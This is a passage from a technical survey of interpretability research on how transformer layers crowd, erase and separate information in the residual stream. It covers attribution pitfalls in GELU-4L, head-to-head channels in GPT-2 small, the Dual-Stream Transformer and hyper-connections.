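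The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most strongly activated each feature. The score improved to 0.381 when it also saw the features' downstream connections, and to 0.355 when it saw the output tokens that each feature directly promotes as well. So the filtered weights contain useful information, but ten groups are a small sample and the ranking was still far from reliable.

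Anthropic's interpretability team now gives less priority to reading whole models in this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved toward work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words.

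## Crowding and erasure in two small language models

In a deeper model, unlike Turner and colleagues' one-layer model, a later layer can remove what an earlier layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that some components do this to free up space. In a small four-layer model, six attention heads remove most of what an earlier head wrote. In GPT-2 small, heads in different layers pass a signal through a few dimensions of the stream, and these dimensions seem to get too crowded when the model has to keep track of about ten items.

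### Direct logit attribution

The deletion matters to researchers partly because it can mislead them when they use direct logit attribution, a common way of measuring how much one component contributes to a prediction. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher who holds normalization fixed can multiply each component's output by the unembedding matrix separately, and the results add up to the model's logits. If a head writes the vector h, its direct contribution to the model's preference for "bottom" over "top" is

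h · (u_bottom − u_top) / s

where u_bottom and u_top are the two tokens' unembedding vectors and s is the factor by which normalization divides the stream.

The total is exact, but a single term is easy to misread. Suppose an early head writes a vector that adds 2 to the logit of "bottom", and a later head removes the vector by writing its negative. Attribution gives the first head +2 and the second −2. A researcher who looks only at the first head will conclude that it promotes "bottom", although the second head removed its vector before the model made its prediction.

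### A head whose output disappears

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case like this in GELU-4L, a model in the style of GPT-2 with four layers, eight heads per layer and a width of 512. The layers are numbered from 0, and the head in question, L0H2, is head 2 in layer 0. To measure how much of its output b remains in the stream a at a later point, they used the projection ratio:

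PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means b is fully present, and 0 means nothing is left along its direction. On 300 random samples of the training data, the median ratio rose to about 1 when L0H2 wrote its output and stayed there through the rest of layer 0 and all of layer 1. After the attention sublayer in layer 2, it fell to 0.12.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to L0H2. Together they remove a median of 90.7% of its output. The middle half of cases falls between 70% and 113%, so the heads sometimes subtract more than L0H2 wrote.

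To test whether the six heads respond to L0H2's output or would write the same vector regardless, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the input the heads use to compute their values, and left everything else unchanged. The ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the heads remove most of L0H2's output because they read it. The ratio still fell somewhat in later layers, which suggests that other components also help remove it.

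Janiak and colleagues define erasure as three steps: a component writes something, other components use it, and another component removes it. Their experiments demonstrate the writing and the removal, but not that any component uses L0H2's output before it is removed, or that later layers write new information into the space this frees. "Memory management" is thus a reasonable but unproven guess about the purpose of the deletion.

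### Prompts on which attribution misleads

At each position in 30 samples, Janiak and colleagues took the model's two most likely next tokens and calculated how much L0H2 contributed to the difference between their logits. They did the same for the part of the six heads' output that depends on L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent effect.

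Then they looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors point in a similar direction to L0H2's output, and wrote prompts for which those tokens are the natural continuation. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Others led to "State" after "Michigan", "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist", and a double underscore after "def" in Python code. In all four cases, attribution assigned L0H2 a significant part of the model's preference for the right token.

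Janiak and colleagues ran L0H2 on 300 unrelated texts instead of the prompt, and its contribution hardly changed. The contribution should have fallen if the head had relied on the prompt, so L0H2 appears to favor "bottom" over "top" whatever the text is about. The same replacement had a large effect on four other heads that attribution had ranked highly.

If L0H2's output stayed in the stream, it would push the model toward predicting "bottom" and "Church" on every text. The heads in layer 2 may therefore be removing it to keep it from affecting the logits, whether or not the stream is short of space.

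Janiak and colleagues recommend checking attribution on varied prompts and combining it with activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's output and runs the rest of the model with the replacement. They also note that they studied one head in one model.

### Channels between GPT-2's heads

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studies how heads in GPT-2 small pass information to heads in later layers. It starts from a mechanism that other researchers had found by running the model on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". A duplicate token head detects that "John" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use this information to make a mover head in layer 9 pay less attention to "John", and the mover head copies "Mary" to the output.

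Merullo and colleagues wanted to find these connections in the weights alone. They began with the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here W₁ is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, W₂ is the matrix through which the later head reads, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The product W₁W₂ is a table of virtual weights, which the score condenses into one number. The score is high when the later head reads the directions that the earlier one writes. In GPT-2 small the score was mostly noise, and heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

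The scores became much clearer when Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into a sum of 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. In the inhibition heads, one or two parts scored far higher with the mover head than the rest. In one head the top part was five standard deviations above the average. The duplicate token head reached the inhibition heads mainly through two parts. But no part stood out in the connection between the two heads that make up an induction head, so not all communication in the model runs through such narrow channels.

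To check that these parts mattered, Merullo and colleagues deleted them from the weights and measured how much more the mover head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the top-scoring part of a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, although for one of the four heads it had little effect. When they deleted all but the top-scoring of each inhibition head's 64 parts, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the part with the largest singular value, which accounts for the most of a head's output, it fell to 0.04. The signal that the mover head reads is therefore a small part of the inhibition heads' output, which may be why the score for whole heads did not reveal it.

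The channel carries a simple signal, a position in the text rather than the identity of a name. Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along its channel and varied the vector's length and sign. At one end of the range, the mover head avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other end it avoided the second, regardless of which name was the right answer.

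Changing a subspace by hand can affect a model through a route the model doesn't normally use. As a check, Merullo and colleagues swapped the channels' contents between pairs of nearly identical prompts. The swap reduced the model's logit preference for the right name by 97.5% and switched its answer in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimized for this purpose achieved 111.5% and 45.1%, so the channels seem to carry most of the signal.

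### Running out of room for a list

A single direction is enough to choose between two names, but not among the items of a longer list. Suppose item i has position k_i along the direction and the channel carries the number q. The channel then adds q × k_i to the item's attention score. Whatever q is, the highest score goes to an item at one end, never to one in the middle. Merullo and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small when they varied one component on lists of more than two objects. The mover head attended most to the first or last object.

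With two dimensions, the items can sit around a circle, and each one scores highest when the signal points toward it. But its lead over its neighbors shrinks as the circle fills up. For n evenly spaced items at distance 1 from the center, and a signal of length 1, the lead is

1 − cos(360°/n)

This is 1.5 for three items, 0.69 for five and 0.19 for ten. The arrangement in a trained model is less regular, but there too every item can have its own place in a small space and still be hard to pick out.

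Merullo and colleagues tested this on what they call the laundry list task. One sentence lists N objects to buy, the next lists all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small got worse as the lists got longer, and it was strongly biased toward the last object.

They then set the signal in the inhibition heads to 9,261 different points in the three-dimensional space formed by the top three channel directions, and recorded which object the mover head attended to most at each point. The space divided into one region for the first object, one for the last, and wedges in between for the others. With around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and started to fragment.

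Finally, Merullo and colleagues put the signal into the region that matched the right answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on three objects, and to about 51% on eight, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on four. They had to know the answer's position to choose the region, so this is not a practical fix, but it does separate two sources of error. Some mistakes occur because the model sends the wrong signal through the channel. Others remain even when researchers choose the signal, and these get more common as the list grows.

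Accuracy also fell as lists grew longer in OPT and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, although the largest Pythia model did well up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues did not check whether these models use the same mechanism, though they found an inhibition head in Pythia-160m that works mainly through a single component. They expect larger models to have more capacity.

The crowding in GPT-2 small is in the three-dimensional channel, and not necessarily in the 768-dimensional stream. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with nearly the same architecture and estimated that its stream uses about 175 dimensions in the middle layers, excluding a few coordinates with very high variance. The other dimensions are not necessarily empty, because the measure gives little weight to features that are rarely active. But Oskin was able to add a new attention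 head in layer 8 and a new neuron in layer 10, and connect them along a random direction. The head fired on "did", and the neuron then moved "good" from 920th to 3rd place among the model's predictions. The addition raised the loss by 0.11 nats. If GPT-2 small has similar spare capacity, widening its stream would not by itself enlarge the list channel, because the heads' weights determine how many dimensions the channel has.

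GELU-4L and GPT-2 small thus handle the shared stream differently. In GELU-4L, later heads clear a direction that an earlier head has written to. In GPT-2 small, a few heads keep their signal within a small subspace that a later head reads, somewhat like the separate blocks in a Transformer Program. This subspace emerged in training rather than by design, and nothing in the architecture prevents other components from writing there too. Merullo and colleagues showed that random heads and other components don't steer the mover head in the same way, but this doesn't establish that the subspace is free of interference. The two studies looked for different things, so each model may do both.

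### Outgrowing old information

A model can also make old information matter less without deleting it. Because of normalization, anything already in the stream counts for less when the total gets bigger. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the length of the stream vector grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers it grows by a factor of

1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9

so a vector written at layer 5 and then left alone counts only about a fifth as much at layer 41.

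If layers added unrelated vectors of equal length, the stream would still grow, but the percentage growth would slow down with depth. In GPT-2 XL it stays roughly constant because later layers write longer vectors. They may do so because it is easier to make an old vector relatively small by writing longer ones than to delete it. To delete a vector exactly, a sublayer has to write its negative at the right length, but the sublayer's input is normalized and doesn't directly contain that length. Writing new information at a larger size doesn't require this precision. In GELU-4L, the heads remove anywhere from 70% to 113% in the middle half of cases, and this wide range fits the idea that exact deletion is hard.

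Growth has a different effect in some larger models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the stream's growth in Llama 3.1 70B. The stream grew rapidly there too, but the sublayers' outputs grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, each layer's contribution dropped sharply around the middle of the network and recovered only in the last few layers. Most layers in the second half therefore add little compared with what has already accumulated, so they don't drown out earlier layers. Some newer residual designs try to solve the problem of these small contributions.

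To measure how well a written vector survives, Oskin added a small vector to the stream at 10% of positions and compared the final stream with and without it. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the two final streams differ only by the added vector. The similarity was 0.11 when the vector was added before layer 2. Adding it before layer 11, the last layer, gave similarities between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of direction.

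The similarity is low because the later layers react to the added vector, and by the end their reactions are much larger than what is left of the vector. Hewitt objects to calling the stream linear because of the same effect. Oskin describes early writes as buried under what follows, but ordinary growth of the stream cannot explain the low similarity, because subtracting one final stream from the other removes everything the later layers would have written anyway.

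### Signs of erasure in larger models

Few researchers have traced a single head's output through a large model the way Janiak and colleagues did. Most of the newer evidence is about whole layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that after the first few layers, most layers in the first half write partly against the existing stream, while those in the second half write partly along it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same pattern across model sizes. Both papers interpret the first half as erasing features. Csordás and colleagues note that this interpretation may not hold if features are in superposition, and that the measure misses new features that a layer writes while it removes old ones.

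*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer's output with the next layer's. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighboring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The opposition was absent early in training and grew over time. Doubling one layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly.

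Here, the very next layer starts removing the information. If the model were deleting it to save space, we would expect it to remain until several layers had had a chance to use it. Patrawala and colleagues therefore suggest, but did not test, that each layer writes several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the two that are wrong.

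Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found a simpler cause. Most recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron adds

φ(g · z) × (u · z) × d

to the stream. Here z is the normalized stream, g and u are the directions that the neuron reads, and d is the direction it writes. The function φ acts as a gate and is close to zero when g · z is negative, but in the usual designs it is slightly below zero. With the function called SiLU, a gate value of −1 gives φ = −0.27. If u · z is 2, the neuron adds −0.54 × d. Many neurons write in roughly the direction they read, so when their gates are closed they subtract a little of whatever they have read.

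In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, 62% to 83% of the gates were closed at any one token. Averaged over all directions, each gated MLP shrank its input by 15% to 46%. The MLPs shrank the previous layer's output from a different token at least as much as its output from the current token, which should not happen if they were selectively suppressing particular outputs.

They also tested this by gradually removing the negative part of φ from Qwen2.5-0.5B during further training. The similarity between neighboring layers went from −0.18 to +0.02, while in a control with the usual φ it stayed at −0.17. The change made the model worse by 0.165 nats, though the gap was still narrowing when training ended. Llama-3.2-1B also lost its opposition between layers and got worse by 0.341 nats.

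Shrinking everything slightly would have much the same effect as growth, since either way older content gets weaker relative to new content, whether or not it is still useful. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured directions rather than individual features, so a model may still remove particular features in ways these averages hide.

Leaky gates cannot explain the deletion in GELU-4L, because its MLPs have no gates and attention heads do the removing. But the comparison suggests testing whether the six heads would also remove an unrelated vector of the same size, a control that Janiak and colleagues did not report. The timing makes general shrinking less likely, because L0H2's output passes through layer 1 almost intact and then loses most of its size in a single sublayer.

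The cancellation also affects attribution in larger models, whatever its cause. Oskin applied a form of direct logit attribution to individual neurons and attention dimensions in 18 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favor. In the model Oskin studied most closely, removing the 4 to 64 components with the largest contributions lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the amount that attribution had assigned to them. The remaining components changed their output and made up the difference.

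## The Dual-Stream Transformer: separate streams for attention and feed-forward output

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, trained small language models in which attention and MLPs write to separate streams. They wanted researchers to be able to inspect the models' internal structure directly. The design raised the loss by a few percent. It is much less clear whether it made the models easier to interpret, because most sublayers still read the sum of the two streams.

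### Two streams, mostly read as one

Each token has two vectors of the same width. The token stream x_t starts as the token's embedding, and only attention writes to it. The context stream x_e starts at zero, and only MLPs write to it. Leaving out normalization, one layer does this:

x_t ← x_t + Attention(x_t + x_e, x_t)

x_e ← x_e + MLP(x_t + x_e)

In the Dual-Stream Transformer, each attention head computes its queries and keys, which determine which positions the head attends to, from the sum of both streams, but it computes its values from the token stream alone. The MLP and the final unembedding matrix take the sum as input.

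If the values were also computed from the sum of the two streams, the Dual-Stream Transformer would be an ordinary transformer, because adding the attention and MLP totals before any layer uses them gives the same result as keeping a single total. A researcher could track the same two totals in any existing model without retraining it. Apart from the restrictions on heads described below, only the rule about values changes what the model can compute.

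Under that rule, no head can copy an MLP's output from one token to another, because the token stream never receives anything from an MLP. In "The capital of France is", an MLP at "France" might compute "Paris", but no later head could carry that result to "is". A head would have to carry the embedding of "France" to "is", and an MLP there would have to look up the capital. MLP outputs can influence other tokens only by changing where heads attend. The restriction does make heads easier to interpret, because whatever a head moves is made of token embeddings that earlier heads may have averaged and transformed.

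Kerce and Fox also trained a version with a frozen token stream, where x_t remains the original embedding at every layer, so every head copies original embeddings. A two-head induction circuit can still work, because the first head's output only has to reach the second head's keys. But no head can pass on what another head has gathered. Attention and MLPs both write to the context stream in this version, so their outputs share one vector again.

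### Channels for heads

Kerce and Fox also divide the streams into one channel per head, so a model of width 512 with eight heads has eight channels of 64 dimensions. The model normalizes each channel separately. Four types of mixing determine what can cross between channels when the model computes values or writes the heads' outputs, and the MLP's two matrices have the same four options.

Suppose there are two channels with two dimensions each, holding (a, b) and (c, d). The table shows what each type of mixing can put into the first channel, where p, q, r and s are learned weights:

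| Mixing | New first channel | Weights in a matrix of width 512 with 8 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | (a, b) | 0 |
| Independent | (pa + qb, ra + sb) | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | (pa + qc, pb + qd) | 64 |
| Dense | Any combination of a, b, c and d in each position | 262,144 |

Kronecker mixing uses a single weight for each pair of channels. If the first channel holds (a, b) and the second holds (c, d), then with weights p = 1 and q = 0.5 the first channel becomes (a + 0.5c, b + 0.5d). It can't receive c without d, and it can't add c to b instead of a. If c marks plural nouns and d marks the past tense, the first channel gets both signals or neither, and the plural signal is added to whatever a was storing. Kronecker mixing therefore makes signals overlap whenever heads communicate, though a researcher can look up the weight in an 8 × 8 table.

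Of independent and Kronecker mixing, only independent mixing can swap a and b, and only Kronecker mixing can bring in c. This contradicts Kerce and Fox's description of the four types as a hierarchy in which each can approximate anything the previous ones can.

In the trained models, the Kronecker weights were close to 1 in the first layers and reached about 3.5 in the last. One head exchanged information with many others. These weights show how strongly one channel feeds another, but not what each channel contains. Queries and keys always use dense matrices, as does the MLP in the version that Kerce and Fox recommend, so only the values and the heads' outputs preserve the channel structure in that version.

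Dividing a stream into channels does not necessarily reduce interference either. With 50 active features in random directions, the noise at width 512 is √(50/512), or about 0.31. If the features are spread evenly over eight channels, each channel has 6.25 active features in 64 dimensions, and the noise is √(6.25/64), also about 0.31. A reader confined to one channel gets no interference from features in the other seven, but the features in its own channel overlap more.

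### The cost in prediction

Kerce and Fox trained six-layer models on grade-school teaching materials in mathematics, science and reading. With a vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens and three passes through the data, the losses were:

| Attention mixing | MLP mixing | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 0.06 |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 0.08 |
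| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 0.20 |

The Dual-Stream Transformer calls its dense model a standard transformer, but that model already has two streams, so its heads can't copy MLP outputs. A separate comparison tested the effect of the second stream, using Kronecker attention, a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and one pass through the data. The loss was 2.58 with a single stream, 2.67 with two streams, and 2.66 with the token stream frozen. The recommended design's loss is therefore probably about 0.15 nats higher than a real standard transformer's, rather than the 0.06 measured against the dense model. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons used different vocabularies and amounts of training.

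The restricted models also have fewer parameters. At width 512, Kronecker mixing removes about 3.1 million weights from the six layers, and making everything independent removes nearly 14 million. That is a lot for models of 23 to 29 million parameters, and smaller models usually predict worse. The loss gap therefore combines the effects of separating the heads and shrinking the model.

Differences in parameter count also complicate the results in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), a companion paper that tests similar designs on simple children's stories. The loss rises from 1.81 for a standard transformer with 22.2 million parameters to 2.10 for a fully independent model with 13.4 million. But parameter count isn't the only factor. Freezing the token stream while keeping all the mixing dense raised the loss by only 0.03 nats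 in a model with 21.2 million parameters. In the school corpus experiment, Kronecker mixing used far fewer weights than independent mixing and did slightly better, which suggests that heads benefit more from exchanging information than from rearranging their own.

Differences this small may not be reliable. In a separate experiment on the number of heads, the Kronecker model with six heads, the same vocabulary size and the same number of passes had a loss of 2.84 instead of 2.48. Kerce and Fox do not explain this gap, which is six times the reported increase in loss from Kronecker mixing. The school corpus is also much narrower than the text used to train commercial models, and they acknowledge that the increases in loss may be larger on more varied data.

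Having two streams doesn't necessarily make a model worse. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) uses one stream to predict the next token and the other to store information for later tokens. At 1.6 billion parameters, this model matched a standard transformer's loss with 2.6 times fewer training tokens.

### Removing a stream

To find out whether the two streams do different jobs, Kerce and Fox removed or replaced one of them in a trained model:

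| Change | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | – |
| Remove the context stream | 3.12 | 9.5% |
| Replace the token stream with random token embeddings | 3.65 | 28% |
| Remove the token stream | 3.89 | 36% |

In the paper's own figures, random embeddings did less damage than removing the token stream, so some of the harm from removing it may come simply from the absence of a vector of normal size. The paper states the reverse, that random embeddings did more damage, and concludes that the model depends on learned structure in the token stream and not merely on having a nonzero vector there.

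Kerce and Fox also take the difference between 36% and 9.5% as confirmation that the streams have separate functions. But the token stream contains the input embedding and everything attention has moved, so we would expect removing it to hurt more in almost any transformer. They could have subtracted the same two totals from their single-stream model to see whether functions are divided any differently in it, but they report no such test.

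The paper doesn't specify at which layer the streams were removed. If the token stream had been missing from the start, the model would have had no access to its input, and an increase of only 1.04 nats would be surprising. The removal probably happened late in the network, in which case the test mainly measures each stream's direct contribution to the prediction.

### Sharpening attention

Another test asks whether the models need to average over several tokens or could simply pick one. At inference time, Kerce and Fox multiplied the attention scores by a factor α before the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each attention weight to the power α and rescaling. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then α = 16 gives the first token 99.97% of the attention. These are the losses for models with a frozen token stream and dense MLPs:

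| Attention mixing | α = 1 | α = 4 | α = 16 | Increase at α = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.16 | 20% |
| Kronecker | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 16% |
| Independent | 1.87 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 27% |

None of the models collapsed, and Kerce and Fox suggest that the models have learned discrete algorithms like those in Transformer Programs. However, an increase of 0.30 nats means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 26% on average, so the models do use softer attention.

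The test also gives little evidence for separate channels, because the dense model tolerated sharpening almost as well as the Kronecker model and better than the independent one. Ordinary transformers can also work with very sparse attention after some further training. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduced the attention connections of models with up to 7 billion parameters to about 0.4% while keeping the original loss.

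Kerce and Fox think Kronecker mixing does best because heads can compensate for each other's mistakes, but they did not test this. Their reason for building the architecture was that standard transformers are hard to study, because other components compensate when a researcher disables one. If heads in the Kronecker model also compensate for each other, experiments on single heads will be misleading there too.

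### Whether the heads became easier to read

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* also compares how well individual heads find the noun that a pronoun refers to. In the model with independent attention, one head attended most strongly to the right noun in 48.3% of cases, whereas the dense model's heads scored 25% to 30%. The companion paper reports the same 48.3% for the same head position, but its best head in a standard transformer scored 46.9%, a difference of less than one case out of the 29 tested. The separated model's good heads were in two neighboring layers, so a researcher might find them more quickly than the standard model's, which were scattered.

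In the companion paper, Kerce and Fox also used prompts such as "Tim saw a box and a key. He used it" and measured how much more the pronoun "it" attended to "key" than to "box". They switched off the heads that depended most on word order and checked whether this difference remained. They reasoned that if it did, the model handled position and meaning separately.

The preference fell by 0.16 standard deviations in the paper's favored design, which has a frozen token stream, independent attention and a dense MLP. It fell by 0.30 in the standard transformer and by 0.67 in the fully independent model. By this measure, the fully independent model was the most entangled, even though it had the most separation. The favored design also had very little preference to begin with. Its average score dropped from 0.0058 to 0.0008, a fall of 86%, compared with 66% for the fully independent model.

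A follow-up, *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026), suggests that separate streams do not prevent a model from compensating for removed heads. Kerce trained two models with frozen token streams, changing only the training objective. The first model had to predict the next token from every layer, and the second only from the last layer. Removing two heads lowered the probability of the correctly capitalized word by 11.4 percentage points in the first model but only 2.1 in the second. Removing another pair lowered the probability of the pronoun with the right gender by 2.0 points in the first model and 0.3 in the second.

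Kerce attributes the weak effects in the second model to other components making up for the missing heads. If so, the extra predictions, not just separating the streams, exposed what the heads do. The tests used only 8 capitalization examples and 16 gender examples, and included no standard transformer. The paper's largest ratio between the two models, 23 to 1, comes from a third test in which neither average effect was clearly different from zero.

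*Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) provides the fairest comparison of architectures because it matches the models' parameter counts. It estimates the number of directions in which changing the activations at an intermediate layer would noticeably change the predicted token probabilities. This number, the effective rank, was only 8 out of 516 dimensions in single-stream models, and separating the streams raised it by up to 22. A low effective rank makes it harder to steer a model's behavior by adding a vector to the stream, because a vector meant to make one token more likely tends to raise the probability of others too. This is a form of interference at the output, but effective rank does not measure how much features overlap inside the model.

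Nobody has yet measured whether these models have less superposition or less interference between features than a standard transformer. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that their architecture doesn't directly address superposition, though they hope it will reduce the need for tools that break activations into features. They base their case for readability mainly on the model's structure.

A direct test would train single-stream and dual-stream models with the same number of parameters, compute their virtual weights, and compare how many of the large ones are useless or harmful, as in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The models would need at least two layers, because a one-layer model has no attention sublayer after the MLP, which makes the two designs identical under dense mixing. In deeper models, the direct connections from MLPs to later heads' values would be zero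 by design. The remaining connections might have less interference, or just as much, since every MLP, query and key still reads the sum of the two streams.

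## Hyper-connections: whether parallel streams come to carry different things

The Dual-Stream Transformer fixes in advance which sublayers write to which stream. With hyper-connections, a model has several copies of the residual stream and learns during training how each sublayer uses them. Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance proposed the design in *Hyper-Connections* (2024) and found that it lowered the loss. Several very large open-weight models now use a version of it. If the copies came to hold different features, those features would interfere less. The smallest models researchers have examined rely mostly on one copy. In a model with 284 billion parameters, the copies differ, but it isn't known whether they hold different features.

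### Reading, writing and mixing

The model first copies each token's embedding n times. Most models use n = 4. The copies form a table X with n rows, one for each stream, and d columns. Every attention or MLP sublayer F then has a read vector p and a write vector q, each with one number per stream, and an n × n mixing matrix A. One update is

X ← A X + q F(p X)

The sublayer's only input is the product p X, a weighted sum of the streams. The model multiplies the sublayer's output by each stream's write weight and adds the result to that stream. Meanwhile, the mixing matrix transfers some content between the old streams.

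Suppose there are two streams of width 2. The sublayer's input is 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (1, 1), and say that its output is (2, −2). The mixing matrix keeps 90% of each stream and takes 10% from the other:

| Step | Stream 1 | Stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Read weight | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After mixing | (1.8, 0.4) | (0.2, 3.6) |
| Write weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| After adding the output | (3.8, −1.6) | (1.2, 2.6) |

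After the last layer, Zhu and colleagues' model adds the streams together and computes the logits from the sum. In their main version, the read, write and mixing weights depend partly on the token. The hyper-connections add only 394,048 parameters to a 1.2-billion-parameter model, because the sublayers keep their usual width.

The weights also give the model an easier way to discard old information. An ordinary transformer has to cancel a vector by adding its negative, or add larger vectors that make it relatively small, but with hyper-connections a small read or mixing weight is enough. Zhu and colleagues calculated how much each layer's output contributed to every later layer's input in a trained model. Most layers relied mainly on the outputs of the few layers just before them and of a few of the earliest layers. Most layers also used the token's embedding, but it was almost absent from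 the final vector.

### Keeping the mixing stable

A 43-layer model has 86 sublayers, so the embedding passes through 86 mixing matrices. If each matrix made it 10% larger, it would grow by a factor of about 3,600. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports similar growth in a 27-billion-parameter model trained at DeepSeek. The combined mixing matrices amplified signals by a factor of up to about 3,000, and the loss jumped during training.

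Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) require every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, which means that its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1. Because the rows sum to 1, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot produce a value larger than the largest old one. Each old stream also passes on all of its content because the columns sum to 1, so the total over the streams stays the same. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold at any depth.

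To obtain a doubly stochastic matrix, the model takes unrestricted numbers, makes them positive with the exponential function, and then divides the columns and rows by their sums in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximate, and the greatest amplification Xie and colleagues measured was about 1.6. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) obtains an exactly doubly stochastic matrix by taking a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams.

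The constraint has a side effect on separation. With two streams, every doubly stochastic matrix keeps a share 1 − a of each stream and takes a share a from the other. This leaves the average of the two streams unchanged and multiplies their difference by

1 − 2a

If a is 0.1, each mixing step leaves 80% of the difference, and ten steps leave 11%. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) analyzes the general case and shows that the average of the streams behaves exactly like the stream of an ordinary residual network. Mixing cannot make identical streams differ. Differences come from unequal writes, and mixing shrinks them unless it leaves the streams unchanged or only reorders them.

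### One vector in, one vector out

However many streams there are, a sublayer reads one vector of width d and writes another of the same width. Two features in different streams can therefore still interfere when a sublayer reads both streams. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes each write as a rank-1 update, which means that every stream receives the same vector at a different scale.

Virtual weights make the limits of the design clearer. If a neuron in an early sublayer writes along v and one in a later sublayer reads along w, having several streams and no mixing changes their virtual weight from w · v to

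(p · q) × (w · v)

where q holds the early sublayer's write weights and p the later one's read weights. If the early sublayer writes only to stream 1 and the later one reads only stream 2, then p · q is zero, and all interference between them disappears. So does every useful connection. The factor is the same for all pairs of neurons in the two sublayers, so it cannot remove a harmful virtual weight and keep a helpful one.

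The factors p · q also cannot vary freely across pairs of sublayers, because with four streams the table of all the factors has rank at most 4. Giving each of 86 sublayers its own channel, as in the disentangled transformer, would take at least 86 streams. In mHC the read and write weights are also always positive, so no factor is exactly zero, and a sublayer cannot subtract one stream from another to cancel something they share. The original hyper-connections allowed negative weights.

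mHC is now in production models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of them, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified version with four streams. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, with 770 billion parameters, also has four streams but uses "identity hyper-connections", in which each stream passes through unmixed. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four branches with a different gating scheme, according to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*.

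### One stream takes over

The streams are identical at the start of the network, and nothing in the architecture distinguishes them. Renumbering them and rearranging the read, write and mixing weights to match would not change the function the model computes, so any division of labor among the streams has to emerge in training.

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, examined whether streams come to carry different things in two small language models with four streams each, a medium one (0.12 billion parameters) and a large one (0.36 billion). Their detailed measurements come from the medium model. One stream soon provided most of each sublayer's input and received most of its output, and it grew much longer than the others in the deeper layers. They think a small early advantage reinforces itself because a stream that receives more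 writes grows longer, so it makes up more of what later sublayers read, and training then favors it further.

To find out where the features were, Alimaskina and colleagues trained crosscoders on every second layer. A crosscoder is a network that breaks several sets of activations down into one shared list of features. For each token it computes a list a of feature activations, most of them zero. From this one list it has to rebuild all four streams, using a separate matrix for each:

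stream s ≈ D_s a

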